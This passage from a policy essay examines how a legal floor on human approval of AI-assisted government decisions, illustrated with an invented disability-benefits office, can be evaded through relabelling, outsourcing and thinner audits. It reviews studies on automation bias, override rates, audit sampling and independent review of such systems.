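The part that survived protects jobs. The 2026 amendment, also published by the New York State Senate, bars public employers from using AI in ways that result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. The rule covers state agencies, local governments, school districts and public universities, and expires on 1 July 2028.

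This resembles a non-regression floor set at the work employees do now. It might cover a change that the model clause misses. If software reads the files, it has taken over a duty, even if an employee still signs the decision. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a leaflet from a public employees' union, presents the law as protection against displacement. The Manhattan Institute objects that the law blocks almost any productive use of AI, even where nobody loses a job or any pay. The objection is persuasive if courts read the wording broadly, but the statute does not define "duties and functions currently performed", and no court or agency had interpreted it when the institute wrote. Unions are the most likely enforcers, and their main concern is their members' work, so they may have little reason to object if staff keep their jobs but stop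 reading claims carefully.

### One benefits office under the model clause

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 disability claims a year. In 2026 its caseworkers spend 25 minutes on each one, reading the medical evidence and applying the rules:

100,000 × 25 minutes = about 41,700 hours

The office then buys software that reads each file and recommends an outcome. Caseworkers approve each recommendation after 20 seconds:

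100,000 × 20 seconds = about 560 hours

At 1,600 working hours a year per person, the work used to take 26 people, and one person could now do it in about four months. An official approved every decision in both years, so the share of decisions "approved by a human" is still 100 per cent.

The office now relabels 30,000 decisions as "preparatory assessments". In these, the software finds that a claimant fails a basic condition. No official approves them, but the office no longer counts them as decisions. It then passes 20,000 claims to a contractor and leaves these out of its count too, because the clause covers only decisions that "an agency makes". Finally, the auditor cuts its yearly sample from 1,000 files to 20, and the office stops approving 2,500 of the decisions it still makes itself.

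| Change, each added to the last | Decisions the clause counts | Share approved by an official | Officials' approvals per 100,000 claims | Officials' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide in 25 minutes | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 41,667 hours |
| Caseworkers approve in 20 seconds | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 556 hours |
| Office relabels 30,000 decisions | 70,000 | 100% | 70,000 | 389 hours |
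| Contractor takes 20,000 claims | 50,000 | 100% | 50,000 | 278 hours |
| Auditor checks less; 2,500 decisions go unapproved | 50,000 | 95%, though the office may report 100% | 47,500 | 264 hours |

Only the last change breaches the clause, and the smaller audit may not reveal it. A random sample of 20 files would contain none of the unapproved decisions about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain some.

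Officials now spend less than one per cent of the time they once did. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the faster approvals, before the office changes a label or signs a contract. The numbers are invented, but any definition that counts only approvals would permit the same change.

The reported share would also stay at 100 per cent if the office stripped caseworkers of the power to reject a recommendation, as Etowah County stripped its new commissioners of their road powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of such arrangements as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

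### What studies of human review have found

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that most research contradicted the texts' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, but often by detaining defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Green argued that oversight rules made faulty systems look safe and shifted the blame for their errors onto front-line staff.

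Later studies support much of this criticism. Bauer cites a randomised study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The AI may also have prevented errors, so this does not show that it made them worse overall. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people working without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. Those who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, even though they could reject its recommendations.

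Attention also fades when a system seems to be working. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. When the defect came immediately after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24. When they had seen one correct task in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing their results from the previous round did not correct this. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task, though this may be because careful people work more slowly. A caseworker who approves good recommendations all day works in conditions much like those of the participants who had just seen a correct task.

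The invented 20-second approval is close to a workload that researchers have tested. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they do not show how many grading errors a person can catch at that speed.

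Removing the AI does not help if staff are still overloaded. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a debt-collection case when the defendant has not responded, and the files average about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that the court had decided for the debt collector. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 per cent should have ended in a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed correction before judgment. A floor set at the court's current level would preserve human authority that is already weak.

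The same team built an AI assistant that links each recommendation to the passage in the file that supports it. In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, reviewers with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than reviewers without it. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the experiment does not show how the assistant would perform under a four-minute limit.

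Frequent disagreement with a system does not prove that review is good. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study in which judges departed from a risk tool's recommendations 30 per cent of the time, yet their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

The best evidence in favour of human authority comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to use it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Children in these families later had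 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same proportion of families.

The workers did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it left them more time to consider what had changed in a family, which was information the algorithm did not have. Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically test the algorithm alone, so they estimated how it would have performed and found that workers using the score probably did better. This is good evidence that human authority can help when people have information the software lacks, discuss the case together and are free to disagree. It is not evidence that approval in 20 seconds by someone who sees only the software's summary would help.

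### Counting claims by what happens to the claimant

Relabelling works in the invented office because the office decides what counts as a decision. If the clause required the office to count every claim it received, the total would again include the 30,000 relabelled claims, and the share would fall to 70 per cent. The clause should also treat as part of the decision any output that largely determines whether someone receives a benefit, as the European court did with SCHUFA's credit scores.

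New York's law has some useful wording. Its AI inventory covers systems that "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence" outcomes affecting people's safety, welfare or rights. But it excludes "basic automation" and simple rule-based programs, so it could leave out a program that rejects every claim with a missing form. The claimant loses the benefit either way, so the model clause should not depend on which technology the office uses.

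A definition based on effects takes a lot of work to apply, because it may cover search and translation tools as well as scoring systems, and someone has to assess each one. It also leaves room to argue over whether an output "largely" determined the result. As in the earlier cases, the burden of proof should fall on the office. If claims are counted, an office can reduce the count by discouraging people from applying or by treating incomplete forms as never received. Decisions that the office starts itself, such as stopping a payment or opening a fraud investigation, need a separate count.

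### Binding contractors

Changing "an agency makes" to "anyone makes for an agency" would bring the contractor's 20,000 claims back into the count. The clause must then specify whose approval is enough. If a contractor's employee can approve a decision, the share could return to 100 per cent even though no public official has seen those claims. If only a public employee can approve one, outsourcing those claims would by itself lower the share to 80 per cent and breach the floor.

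The office could comply by having its own caseworkers decide those claims after the contractor has prepared them. At 25 minutes each, that would take about 8,300 hours, or the work of five people, and would cancel much of the contract's saving. The clause would also have to list the tasks that only officials may perform, as Hesse's traffic decree does, so that the contractor could not settle the outcome beforehand.

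### Measuring time and information

A minimum time per decision would rule out 20-second approvals, but a permanent minimum of 25 minutes would be too strict. If an assistant saved the office as much time as the one in the Los Angeles experiment saved law students, a decision would take about 18.5 minutes and the office would save about 10,800 hours a year. The 25-minute minimum would forbid this even if accuracy improved.

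*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI in software development, recommends allowing more time than a competent reviewer needs. An agency could work out how much time a reviewer needs by testing how long trained caseworkers take to find known errors in different types of claim. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the software or the claims changed much. An official could still get around any time rule by opening a file and doing something else until the minimum time has passed.

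The office could also record which documents a caseworker opened before approving a decision. Most case-management software could do this cheaply. The records would show if someone approved claims without opening the medical evidence, but not whether those who opened it had read it. Staff might reasonably object to such close monitoring, particularly if managers used the records to demand faster work.

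### Override rates and how to game them

An override is a decision in which the official rejects the software's recommendation. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which examines six state and county systems, uses the frequency of overrides to judge whether human oversight is nominal. An override rate of zero is a bad sign if the software is known to make mistakes, but a higher rate is much harder to interpret.

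Suppose two offices each use software that gets 4,000 of 100,000 claims wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 400 | 2,800 |
| Correct recommendations changed to wrong decisions | 3,600 | 200 |
| **Errors in the final decisions** | **7,200** | **1,400** |

Office A has a higher override rate than Office B, and its rate matches the software's error rate. But Office A's staff nearly doubled the number of errors, while Office B's staff removed about two thirds of them. If a law required overrides in 4 per cent of cases, a manager could meet the target by telling staff to reject recommendations more or less at random.

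Counting only overrides that an independent reviewer confirms were right would distinguish the two offices, but someone would have to decide a sample of the claims again. Staff could still raise the figure by rejecting recommendations over trivial mistakes, and an agency could keep poor software because it makes plenty of easily corrected errors. A fixed minimum would also penalise better software. If the software made only 400 errors, even perfect reviewers could not correct more than 400. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that many corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well as counting them.

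The share of errors that reviewers catch is a better measure than the number of overrides. An agency can estimate it by planting claims with known errors among the real ones, a method *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends. It needs to remove the planted claims before they can affect payments, and to invent new ones regularly so that staff do not learn to recognise them. If the results in *Looks Fine to Me* hold more widely, a visible failure may make people more careful for a short time, so a cluster of obvious test cases could make reviewers' normal performance look better than it is.

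Reviewers can also lose the skills on which the whole arrangement depends. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who supervise automated systems for long periods get less practice in the judgments they may need to make, and become worse at them. They recommend rotating staff and preserving their professional skills. The benefits office could have caseworkers decide a random 5 per cent of claims without seeing a recommendation:

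5,000 × 25 minutes = about 2,080 hours a year

Having caseworkers decide a sample of claims themselves would take one or two people. It would keep caseworkers in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the software's on the same claims. The main risk is that the office assigns its best staff, so the sample shows what a few experts can do rather than what an ordinary reviewer does.

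### A fixed minimum of audits

An audit can be useful even if it covers a small share of decisions. If a random sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below about three divided by the number of cases checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, calculates that 140 cases without an error put the rate below 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred would put it below 1 per cent, but the invented office's reduced audit of 20 cases could only put it below about 14 per cent, even if it found no errors.

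The size of the office makes little difference to these figures. Deciding 300 claims again, at 25 minutes each, would take 125 hours, which is little work for an office that handles 100,000 claims. A clause could therefore fix the minimum in law. It could also require the auditor to decide each case before seeing the original result, since the auditor might otherwise defer to a caseworker who had deferred to the software.

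The calculation assumes that the auditor selects cases independently. It also describes the average error rate, which can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 400 claimants need an interpreter and the office gets half of their claims wrong. These 200 errors are 0.2 per cent of all decisions, so a random audit of 300 would miss all of them about 55 per cent of the time. The auditor would need to sample such groups separately, which would increase the cost.

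Appeals cannot replace audits. As *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out, people may fail to complain because they do not know how or because they fear the consequences. Fixing the number of audits does not guarantee their quality, since an underfunded auditor can complete all 300 required audits by checking only for signatures.

### Outside review of every downgrade

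The floor could require an independent body to approve in advance any change that removes a system or group of decisions from its scope. This would have stopped the office from relabelling 30,000 decisions on its own authority. It would also avoid the problem in the American inventories, where agencies could downgrade their own AI uses and sometimes gave no public reason.

The workload looks manageable. American federal agencies reported 110 exemptions for 2025, and three people could review that many in a year even if each review took a full week. Minor technical changes should be exempt, because otherwise the rule would invite the objection about where to draw the line that defeated the Alabama commissioners.

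Review by the outside body delays changes, including those that correct an obvious mistake. A deadline would help, but if a missed deadline counted as approval, a government could defeat the rule by underfunding the reviewer. An agency could also avoid needing a downgrade by never putting a new system under the floor. The outside body therefore also needs to check initial classifications in the listed functions, and it needs access to usage records so that it does not have to rely on the agency's description.

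Green would go further by requiring an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could not adopt the system until the justification had received public review and approval. This directly addresses the false reassurance he criticises. But field evidence is hard to obtain before a system is in use, so the rule would have to allow small trials, and an agency might keep extending a trial to avoid the full review.

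### When human review makes decisions worse

All these repairs assume that the human contribution is worth keeping. If software is more accurate than officials, a floor on human authority could force a government to make more mistakes. Office A in the example would have made 4,000 errors instead of 7,200 if its staff had accepted every recommendation.

Substantial evidence supports this objection. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and increase it otherwise. Human review could therefore become more harmful as software becomes more capable.

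The comparison sets a high standard, because officials working with AI can do better than officials alone and still count as a loss if the AI alone would have done better. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. An agency choosing between its current staff and the same staff with AI would still gain from adding AI. The objection applies when full automation is a realistic alternative.

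The child-protection trial also shows that the result is not inevitable. Its algorithm was highly predictive, but the workers knew things missing from its data. They could also consider whether an investigation would help a child, while the score only estimated risk.

The clause could meet the objection by letting an agency ask for a lower share in a particular function. The agency would have to publish a comparison of decisions by officials, by the software, and by officials using the software, based partly on the random 5 per cent of claims that caseworkers decide unaided. An outside body would check the comparison, and the legislature would then lower the reference level openly. This follows the justification test used for the earlier cases, and the agency would not need to pretend that nominal approvals are real decisions.

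People would still have some authority even if they did not approve each claim. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting a single output from systemic oversight, in which people examine many decisions and can redesign or retrain the system. Officials in the benefits office could carry out oversight of this kind, hear appeals and stop the software if its error rate rose. But this would protect claimants only if the officials had the staff and legal power to act.

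Even if agencies could apply for exceptions, claimants would continue to suffer avoidable errors while the agency ran its trial and the legislature considered the results. The agency could also choose a definition of accuracy that favored its software. Software that prevents overpayments might look excellent in a comparison that ignored people it had wrongly refused, so the agency would need to report overpayments and wrongful refusals separately.

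Accuracy is also easier to define for some decisions than for others. Software can check whether a form arrived before a deadline, and there is little reason to make an official approve every result. But when the question is whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing the deadline, an official can ask her what happened and may learn something that was never in the file.
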